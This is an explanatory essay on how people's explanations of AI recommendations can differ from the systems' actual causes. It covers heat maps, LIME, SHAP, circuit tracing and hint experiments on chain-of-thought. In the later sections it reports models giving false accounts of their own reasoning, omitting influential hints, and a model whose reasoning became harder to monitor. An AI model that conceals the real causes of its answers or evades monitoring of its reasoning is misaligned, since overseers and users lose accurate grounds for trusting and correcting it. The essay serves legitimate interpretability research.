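# When people's explanations of AI recommendations differ from the system's own reasons

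## What does it mean to explain an AI system's recommendation?

Hospitals, banks and courts use AI systems to advise people on decisions such as which scan to read first or whom to lend to. Most of these systems learn by adjusting a very large number of internal values until their outputs fit past cases. The resulting system is usually too complex for anyone, including its developers, to tell why it produced a particular output. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to explain these outputs. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, loosely describes the field as work on agents that reveal the causes behind their own or another agent's decisions. People who act on a recommendation usually form a view of why the system made it without waiting for such an explanation, and that view can be wrong even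 when the recommendation is right.

Suppose a hospital uses a triage tool to flag chest X-rays that are likely to show pneumonia, and staff move the flagged films to the top of the reading list. A doctor opens a flagged film, notices a faint shadow at the base of the left lung, and thinks the tool flagged the film because of the shadow. The tool was actually responding to signs that the image came from a portable scanner. Staff take portable scanners to patients who are too ill to travel to the X-ray room, so those signs went together with pneumonia in the training data. The tool would have flagged this film even if someone had painted out the shadow. Real models have picked up similar cues. The review *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that covid-19 models picked up the portable marker. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026),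 in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, examined a model that probably picked up chest drains.

### Reasons, stated explanations and rationalisations

The system's reasons are the features of the input and the internal steps that caused its output. A counterfactual test identifies them by checking whether the output changes when they are altered. In the invented case, the reasons include the scanner signs but not the shadow, because the flag disappears without the signs and stays without the shadow. Calling these causes "reasons" does not imply that the tool has beliefs, though people easily assume it does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give the example of a translation program that consistently renders "doctor" with male grammatical forms. A user may conclude that the program believes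 all doctors are male, although it has no explicit system of beliefs.

A stated explanation is what the system or an added tool shows the user to account for the output, such as a heat map laid over the film, a list of weighted factors or a written sentence. The doctor's own explanation, that the system flagged the film because of its shadow, is a rationalisation. The term doesn't imply bad faith, and her guess was reasonable given what was on the screen. A mismatch is a difference between a person's rationalisation and the system's reasons.

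Whether there is a mismatch depends partly on the question being asked. Miller found that people ask why something happened instead of something else, and that they expect one or two causes in reply, hardly ever the complete set. The doctor's implicit question is why the tool flagged this film instead of not flagging it, and the shadow is the wrong answer. If the tool also gave each film a score, the shadow might be the right answer to the question of why this film scored higher than another portable film.

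### Three ways to arrive at the wrong reason

Suppose the hospital adds software that draws a heat map on each flagged film, and the map highlights the shadow. The doctor reads the map as its designers intended and comes away with a false belief about why the film was flagged. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reports what caused the output, and plausible when people find it convincing. The map is plausible to the doctor because she would have looked for a shadow herself. As *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out, an explanation can even be correct about the case and still be unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion by another route. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination. Its example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the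 accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Plausibility is also much easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers can show people explanations and record their reactions, as *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes. Nobody can observe a model's decision process as directly, so researchers test faithfulness with proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Developers who improve what they can measure will therefore tend to produce persuasive explanations, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on language models already favors plausibility too much.

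One objection to asking for faithfulness at all comes from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a perfectly faithful and complete explanation of an opaque model would equal the model, which would then not be opaque. This seems right about complete explanations, but the doctor only needs to know whether the flag would have disappeared if the same patient had gone to the fixed scanner. An explanation can be faithful on that point while leaving out nearly everything else.

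A faithful explanation can still mislead. Suppose the heat map now highlights the upper corner of the film, where the portable marker sits, and part of the highlighted area covers the top of the lung. The doctor ignores the corner and misreads the highlighting as a finding in the lung. Heat maps are easy to misread this way because they show which area mattered but not what about it mattered. Afroogh and colleagues describe pathologists filling in the rest with their own assumptions.

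Jacovi and Goldberg showed that people can badly misread an explanation even when it meets the usual standard of faithfulness. They studied text classifiers in which one component selects some words from a text and a second classifies the text from those words alone. The user sees the selected words as a highlight, which counts as faithful because the second component provably had no other input. But the first component could in effect choose the answer and encode it in the pattern of the highlight, for instance by marking words near the beginning for one answer and words near the end for the other. Readers would then be wrong to assume, as they naturally do, that the meaning of the words drove the decision.

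Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the classifiers' decisions from the positions of the highlights alone, without the words. For one classifier, their predictions were about 69% accurate on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and about 41% accurate on a news dataset, where guessing gives 25%. On another dataset, predictions from the same classifier's highlights were barely better than chance. The result shows that the usual definition of a faithful highlight doesn't rule out a classifier using this hidden signal, though Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge it doesn't prove that the classifiers used it.

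In the original version of the X-ray case, the doctor had no heat map or any other explanation. She saw only a flag and a film, and based her rationalisation on her own knowledge of what pneumonia looks like. Afroogh and colleagues describe the general tendency as a form of confirmation bias in which people assume that the model used the feature they would find important.

It matters whether the heat map is unfaithful or the doctor has misread it, because the remedies differ and can work against each other. A more faithful heat map wouldn't help a doctor who misreads it. Training doctors to read heat maps closely would reduce misreading, but it would also make them more confident in an unfaithful map.

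### Right recommendations, wrong reasons

The doctor can be right about why the tool flagged the film even when the tool is wrong about the patient, and vice versa. The table gives four versions of the invented case. In each, the tool flags the film and the doctor thinks the tool responded to the shadow.

| | The tool responded to the shadow | The tool responded to the scanner signs |
|---|---|---|
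| The patient has pneumonia | Right recommendation, right supposed reason | Right recommendation, wrong supposed reason: the shadow is pneumonia, but the tool would have flagged the film without it |
| The patient does not have pneumonia | Wrong recommendation, right supposed reason: the shadow is an old scar | Wrong recommendation, wrong supposed reason: the shadow is an old scar, and it played no part in the flag |

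The doctor gains most from a correct rationalisation when the tool has responded to a scar. She knows what set off the flag, so she looks at the shadow, recognises the scar and dismisses the recommendation with good reason. When the tool has responded to the scanner and the patient happens to have pneumonia, no error alerts her, and the hospital's accuracy figures count the film as a success. That success may also strengthen the false belief about what the tool responded to. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with heat maps, reports that people tend to assume wrongly that the features used in correctly classified images are relevant and those used in misclassified images are irrelevant.

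Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of news verification in which 25% of the written explanations that the language model GPT-4 generated gave an incorrect rationale for a correct reliability label. They take this as a sign that AI systems can reach right answers through wrong reasoning. But the figure shows only that GPT-4 can give a bad argument for a correct label, not whether that argument had any part in producing the label.

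### When a mismatch does harm

Many mismatches do no harm. The doctor who wrongly believes the tool responds to shadows can still predict its flags well enough by looking for shadows, as long as shadows and portable scanners mostly occur together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the tool flags every film with portable-scanner signs and no others. Consider 100 films from before the hospital starts using its portable scanners for routine checks on healthier patients, and 100 from after.

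| Films out of 100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow and portable signs | 30 | 30 |
| Neither | 62 | 22 |
| Portable signs, no shadow | 5 | 45 |
| Shadow, no portable signs | 3 | 3 |
| Films on which the doctor's rule predicts the tool correctly | 92 | 52 |

Before the change, the doctor's rule matches the tool's output on 92 films out of 100, so she would have little reason to doubt it. Afterwards it matches on only 52, although the tool is the same, because the two supposed causes of a flag, the shadow and the scanner, no longer appear together as often. Only someone who knew the system's reasons could have predicted this drop.

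The number of films with a shadow and no portable signs stays at three. If doctors read every film the same day and use flags only to order the queue, these three patients wait a few hours longer. But if doctors start to treat a missing flag as evidence of clear lungs, they will miss all three diagnoses. The rule was never accurate enough for that use, even at 92 out of 100. These are also the errors a doctor is least likely to notice, because she can spot a mistaken flag on a clear lung as soon as she opens the film, but nobody will find an unflagged shadow until someone looks at that film.

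The harm depends on the task as well as on the size of the mismatch. Afroogh and colleagues similarly endorse the idea that users want an "actionable understanding", one sufficient for their purpose. They also argue that experts can often verify a system's outputs without understanding its inner workings, much as patients take medicines without knowing the pharmacology. However, verifying outputs under one set of conditions doesn't show that they will be reliable under others. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that a model scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospital systems that had supplied its training data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, though the researchers could not identify every factor behind the difference.

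### Trust, reliance and the human in the loop

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, which researchers measure through ratings or by whether people delegate decisions to it. Reliance is acting on the system's recommendation, and overreliance is acting on it when it is wrong. A person's reliance may not match their trust. A doctor with forty films waiting may follow a tool's flags even though she doubts them, and a colleague who rates the tool highly may still overrule it on a particular patient. *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) attributes automation bias to too much trust and algorithm aversion to too much distrust, but an experiment that recorded only whether doctors followed the tool could not confirm those causes. The paper also warns that a heat map, which reduces a model's complicated internal state to two dimensions,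 can give users a false impression that they understand the model.

The doctor in the invented case is a human in the loop, a person who takes part in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. *A Quantum Decision Approach for Human-AI Decision-Making* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) adopts this definition from Crootof and colleagues, along with a list of nine roles such a person can fill. A mismatch matters more for some of these roles than for others. A doctor whose role is to correct the tool's errors needs to know where it is likely to fail, and one who has to justify the decision needs a reason that is true. The list also includes roles that only involve slowing automated decisions down or preserving a job, which a person can fill without knowing the system's reasons.

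Humr and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a mismatch between AI and human rationalisation introduces uncertainty into human decisions. In *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2025) wrote more cautiously that this may happen, and recommended modelling it with probability rules from quantum theory.

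## What moves an AI system's output, and does the system say so?

Some systems are simple enough that anyone can see what caused an output. A linear score, for example, multiplies each feature of a case by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose the hospital replaced its triage tool with a linear score that uses three features and flags any film with 3.5 points or more. The table shows how it would score the film in the invented case.

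| Feature | Value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness of the shadow, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Portable-scanner signs, 1 if present | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Fever, in degrees Celsius above 37 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 4.6 |

Without the shadow, the film would score 3.6 and keep its flag, but removing the scanner signs would lower the score to 1.6 and remove the flag. A doctor who saw the table would know that she had been wrong about the shadow, but also that it was not quite irrelevant. If the patient had no fever, the film would score 4.0 and be flagged with the shadow, but score 3.0 and lose the flag without it.

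Even this list needs careful reading. A small weight doesn't mean a feature matters little, since the weight for fever would be even smaller if the hospital measured temperature in Fahrenheit. The points also compare each feature with zero, and the doctor may have a different comparison in mind. In an intensive care unit where every film comes from a portable scanner, the scanner signs add three points to every patient's score, so they can't explain why the tool flagged one patient there and not another.

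### Why a neural network has no such list

Most tools that read images are neural networks. The network multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. It does this thousands of times in parallel, and the results become the inputs to the next layer, which repeats the process. Because of the function between layers, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of many others. The developers can print every weight, but no single weight represents a feature such as a shadow.

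The difficulty arises with only two features. Suppose a network gives a film 0 points if it has neither a shadow nor scanner signs, 1 point for a shadow alone, 3 points for scanner signs alone, and 6 points for both. The shadow adds 1 point to a film without scanner signs and 3 points to a film with them. If a film has both, removing the shadow lowers the score by 3 and removing the scanner signs lowers it by 5. Those reductions add up to 8, but the score is only 6. Anyone who wants a list of points per feature has to choose a rule for dividing up the 6, because the network doesn't contain one.

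Looking at single neurons, the small units that do the adding, doesn't help much either, because a neuron in a language model typically performs many seemingly unrelated functions (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Researchers think this happens partly because the models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

Training also doesn't teach a network to tell medical cues from accidental ones, because using any cue that predicts the right label lowers its error. A well-known case is the pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues tested in 2018. Pneumonia was far more common in one of the two hospital systems that supplied its training X-rays, so a network could score well by telling the systems apart, without learning much about lungs. Zech and colleagues found that networks could identify the hospital system from the X-ray almost perfectly.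 This is consistent with the model's lower score at a third hospital system, where the cue would not have helped. But these results don't show what drove the output on any one X-ray, because a network may recognise the hospital system without using that information to predict pneumonia.

### Estimating the reasons from outside

Developers can't read a system's reasons directly from its weights, so they use software to estimate them. Some of this software produces a saliency map, a heat map like the one in the invented case. For the simplest kind, the software calculates how much the score would change if each pixel alone became very slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effects.

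LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the case, for instance with patches of the film greyed out, and records the network's score for each. It then fits a linear model to these scores, giving more influence to copies that are closer to the original, and shows the user the fitted weights. This linear model is called a local surrogate model because it is a simple model that stands in for the network near one case.

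SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each feature the average of what it adds:

points for a feature = average over all orders of (score just after adding it − score just before)

In the example with 6 points, the shadow adds 1 point if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 2. The scanner signs add 3 or 5, so their share is 4. These shares add up to the score, unlike the drops in score from removing each one. With hundreds of features there are too many orders to try, so the software uses a sample or an approximation. It also has to replace absent features with something, usually values from other cases.

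*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) notes that LIME and SHAP both assume a linear structure, and that researchers judge the fitted model by how well it predicts the complicated model's outputs on nearby inputs. The two methods can disagree about a single output even when both calculate without error. Suppose a tool gives a film up to 3 points for the brightness of its portable marker, with the full 3 at brightness 1 or above, and adds 1 point for a shadow of darkness 1. It flags any film that scores 3 or more. A film with a marker of brightness 2 and a shadow of darkness 1 scores 4.

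| Method | Marker | Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (effect of a tiny change) | 0 | 1 |
| Removing each feature in turn | 3 | 1 |
| LIME, with only small changes to the film | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, with copies that have or lack each feature | 3 | 1 |
| SHAP, compared with a film that has neither | 3 | 1 |
| SHAP, compared with portable films that have no shadow | 0 | 1 |

The saliency map highlights only the shadow, because making an already bright marker slightly brighter does not change the output, even though the system would still flag the film without the shadow and would not flag it without the marker. All six rows are correct answers to different questions, and a doctor can rarely tell from a heat map which question it addresses. To learn whether the same patient would have been flagged on the fixed scanner, she needs the second row.

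Real networks have further sources of disagreement. A film with a grey square over one lung is unlike any film the network has learned from, so its score on that film may not reflect how it treats real ones. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, raise a similar problem for language models, which may still predict a text's sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses it. They also cite evidence that models with comparable accuracy can produce substantially different explanations. So a hospital that updates its tool and finds the accuracy unchanged can't assume that the tool's reasons are unchanged.

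### What a language model does and what it reports

A user can ask a language model how it reached an answer, which seems to avoid the need for these estimates. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared one such reply with what happened inside the model.

They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a replacement model that approximately reproduces its internal activity, using 30 million artificial units that often stand for a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which units influenced which others on the way to the output, then checked the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model. For example, when they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the tracing suggested that the model first arrived at Texas and then at Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas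 with that for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

When prompted to add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at about 92, using units for adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other dealt only with the last digits, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in that same conversation and found the same two paths, not the schoolbook method.

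They attribute the difference to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do sums by having its internal values adjusted until its answers were right. This process doesn't require the explanation to match the method. The explanation is also hard to doubt because it describes a correct way to do the sum, and probably the one the user would have used.

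Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes a closer match between a model's written working and its internal steps. On a problem that involved the square root of 0.64, the working was faithful, and the researchers found internal activity for the intermediate step. On a problem that involved the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they gave the model a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to produce steps that would lead to it.

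Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model a short description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which one further symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances and gave preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as its reason. Units for preeclampsia inside the model were active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. In this case, the reason the model gave was one of the causes of its suggestion.

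These case studies can't show how often each kind of reply occurs. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are among the successes. Even in the successful cases, the method captured only a small fraction of what the model did. The addition example shows that a model can answer correctly and give a false account of how it got there, but not that this is typical.

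### How often models mention a planted hint

Researchers can measure how often a stated explanation leaves out a cause by introducing a cause themselves. They give a model a multiple-choice question, record its answer, and ask again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, they take the hint to be the cause and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. For many recent models, this reasoning is a long text written before the answer.

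*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues used this design in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. Five of the six kinds were pieces of text, and these changed the answer 10,276 times. A language model acting as judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it.

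For DeepSeek-R1, Young's figure was 74.8%, almost twice that of Chen and colleagues. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the company serving the model may have updated it. The way responses were judged did affect the results. A second procedure, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For Qwen3.5-27B, it gave 98.9% instead of 68.3%. A single percentage from such a test is therefore weak evidence of how open a model is, though every procedure found that some influential hints went unmentioned.

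How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those that quoted a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. Of the three, the professor's opinion is closest to ordinary use. A doctor who mentions a senior colleague's diagnosis in her question might get the same diagnosis back, supported by a purely clinical argument, and mistake it for an independent second opinion.

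Some of the unacknowledged switches may be due to chance rather than the hint, because any change to a prompt can change a close answer. Each type of hint appeared in 5,976 runs. The hint about an earlier answer produced 650 switches, while a hint that only moved the wrong option to the top of the list produced 186. If nearly all of those 186 were due to chance, a similar number of chance switches could account for up to 44% of the about 419 unacknowledged switches that followed the earlier-answer hint, which would leave more than half not explained by chance.

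Users who see only the final answer learn about the hint less often than these rates suggest. In a rougher count by keyword, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and then suppress it. The count doesn't establish this, since a longer text has more chances to contain a keyword, and a brief answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

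Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating an unmentioned hint as proof of an unfaithful explanation. Any short account of a large computation leaves things out, so the explanation may only be incomplete. They tested three small models and generated many reasoning texts for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it rose to almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in formatting or data tags, generating more texts made little difference. They also found that texts omitting the hint could still affect the answer. In many of their settings, replacing such a text with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time.

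Zaman and Srivastava are right that these texts are more than decoration, and they don't claim that all such reasoning is faithful. But the difference between an incomplete explanation and an unfaithful one matters less to a person deciding whether to act on a recommendation than to a researcher. The person deciding usually reads one explanation, not 16. If it leaves out the thing that changed the answer, she will form the wrong view of what the answer depends on, even if every sentence is accurate.

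Models can fail to disclose what influenced their answers even when no one has planted a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used naturally worded prompts and found models that justified their answers without disclosing a systematic bias behind them. Models trained to reason at length generally did this less often, but they still did it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well others can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. But OpenAI says its evidence of possible evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

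### Whether explanations help to predict the next answer

Hint experiments are designed to find failures, but Mayne and colleagues asked how much a model's stated explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on a similar case, which researchers call simulatability. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, an observer should be able to predict that the diagnosis may change for a younger patient.

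The researchers used seven datasets. Six covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, staff leaving a company and the results of a bank's marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. A model answered a question about one case and explained its answer. The researchers then chose a counterfactual, a second case that differed from the first in at most two features. Except in the dilemmas, the second cases were real records from the same dataset, which avoided describing patients who could not exist. A second model saw both cases and the first model's answer to the first case, then predicted its answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it.

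Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families on 7,000 pairs of cases, and averaged the results over five predictors. Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% of the time with them. The improvement is 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.50, or a gain of about 35%. The gain is a share of the possible improvement because a predictor who is already nearly always right has little room to improve. A gain of 100% means that explanations made the predictions perfect, and a negative gain means they made them worse.

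Every model's explanations improved predictions on average. The gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a small Gemma model, and was between 28% and 35% for most of the large commercial models. The gain varied more by subject, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. It was negative for some combinations of model and dataset. One Gemma model's explanations made predictions on the moral dilemmas clearly worse, with a gain of −30.4%.

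One pair of cases shows how an explanation can help. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a poorly paid saleswoman who had recently joined a company would soon leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time there as the strongest factor, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stressed that her pay was low for her age and education. For a similar woman with a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 again predicted that she would leave. All five predictors anticipated these second answers correctly when they had the model's own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's. A manager who saw only the two matching recommendations in the first case could not have known that they rested on different factors.

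Other explanations led every predictor to a wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call these highly misleading and report their frequency for ten of the models, including 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the men and the women and changed nothing else, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal.

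The explanation would have been a reasonable argument from a person, which is why it misled the predictors. The models answered each version only once, so part of the reversal might be random variation. Mayne and colleagues tested this by running two other models repeatedly, and concluded that inconsistent answers did not cause most of the unfaithfulness. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white, never-married woman in an executive job and gave her occupation as the main factor. It reversed the prediction for a black, divorced woman with the same job and education, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Such cases were not typical of the income data, where changes in education and occupation were more likely to produce misleading explanations than changes in race or sex.

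It is less clear whether the gains come from self-knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to describe that process. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other families. Mayne and colleagues take this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. If so, that knowledge accounts for a small part of the gain, because most of it remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to the first one's internal steps. The difference might also arise without introspection, if a model's learned associations shape both its explanation and its answer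 to the next case.

Part of the gain may also come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change too often when the second case differed from the first. On pairs where the answer stayed the same, one predictor made this mistake 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% with one. The two strongest predictors, which made fewer such mistakes without explanations, improved by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

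All five predictors were language models, so the experiment shows that the explanations contain usable information about later answers, but not that a doctor or a manager would extract it. A person has her own idea of what should matter in the case and may read the same text differently. She also has less time than software to compare two cases feature by feature.

The hint experiments and the prediction experiment measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. An explanation may correctly name three ordinary features that affected the answer but omit the professor's opinion that tipped it. It would fail the hint test but still help an observer predict the system's answers in the next ten cases. Mayne and colleagues add that hint tests will become less useful as hints stop changing models' answers. Both kinds of experiment are compatible with stated reasons that are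 informative on average but wrong in a particular case. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from about 72% to about 82%, but nothing in the explanations showed which predictions would still be wrong. A hospital can use this average to choose between tools, but a doctor can't tell from an explanation whether her patient's case is one that would be predicted wrongly.

### Is "reason" the right word?

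Some people would not call any of these causes reasons. A person's reason is something she takes to count in favour of a decision, and she can defend it, weigh it against others or give it up if someone shows her it is mistaken. A neural network does none of this with a bright marker in the corner of an X-ray. On this view, talking about the system's reasons encourages people to imagine, mistakenly, that the tool thinks about the X-ray as a doctor would.

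The causal sense of "reason" is enough for predicting what a tool will do. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) separate why a system behaved as it did from why its behaviour was correct. In their example, a self-driving car misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50 because there is dirt on its camera. The car speeds up, hits a hidden bump and crashes into a wall. The dirt is a cause of the speed, because the car would have driven more slowly with a clean camera. The bump is a cause of the crash but not of the speed. The paper makes this distinction while leaving open whether an AI system can have mental states.

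The addition example shows why the two questions should be kept separate. "I carried the 1" is a good demonstration that 36 and 59 make 95, but a false description of how the model arrived at 95. The demonstration is enough for someone who only wants to check the sum, but someone who wants to know which sums the model is likely to get wrong needs to know what causes its answers. The scanner signs are a reason for the flag in the sense that they caused it, but they give the doctor no grounds for treating the patient.

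## Why do people give explanations that differ from the system's reasons?

The doctor in the invented case had only a flag and a film to go on, so her wrong guess about the tool is not surprising. But people also give wrong reasons for their own choices, even though they might expect to know those reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which psychologists changed something that influenced people's behaviour and then asked them what had influenced it. They concluded that people often can't report such causes and instead name whatever seems plausible. On this view, people explain AI recommendations the same way they explain their own behaviour.

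### Wrong reasons for one's own choices

In an experiment presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers tend to hold off on the first things they see. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

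In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, where the expected answer was Tide. Across eight such tests, memorising a related pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students accepted that the words had probably had an effect.

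Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier that resembles the tests that plant hints for language models. Participants had to bring together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. Some participants had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

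Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging how plausible a cause is, although they may feel that they are looking inward. They base this judgement on general theories about what causes what, which come from their culture, past experience or a resemblance between cause and effect. A shopper has a theory that a stocking's weave affects its quality, but no theory that its place on a table does. Nisbett and Wilson also cite research in which people overlooked strong patterns that they had no theory to expect, and saw nonexistent patterns that their theories predicted. A doctor who expects flags to follow shadows could therefore keep seeing that pattern in the tool's output for a long time, even if it is not there.

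If people use general theories to explain their own judgements, an outsider with the same theories should explain those judgements equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with an application for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts about the applicant, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants read the file, judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each judgement. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect their judgement of someone. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

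| Judgement | Participants' reports compared with the true effects | Participants' reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The participants and the observers were both accurate about intelligence, where people broadly agree on what should count. On the other three judgements, the two groups gave similar wrong answers. Each correlation compares only five facts, so the individual figures are imprecise. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that participants did have some access to their own mental processes.

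A doctor explaining a flag is like these observers. She has a general theory of what suggests pneumonia, but she cannot see the process that produced the flag. Her theory works well for explaining radiologists, who learned to look for shadows, but the tool learned to use whatever predicted the labels.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

The stocking experiment shows that shoppers as a group were wrong about the influence of position, but it doesn't show which shoppers were wrong, because some would have preferred the right-hand pair anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to identify individual false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter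 handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected instead.

Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Including swaps they reported noticing in a later interview raised the figure to at most 26%. Even when participants had unlimited time and the two faces looked very different, they immediately noticed no more than 27% of the swaps. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

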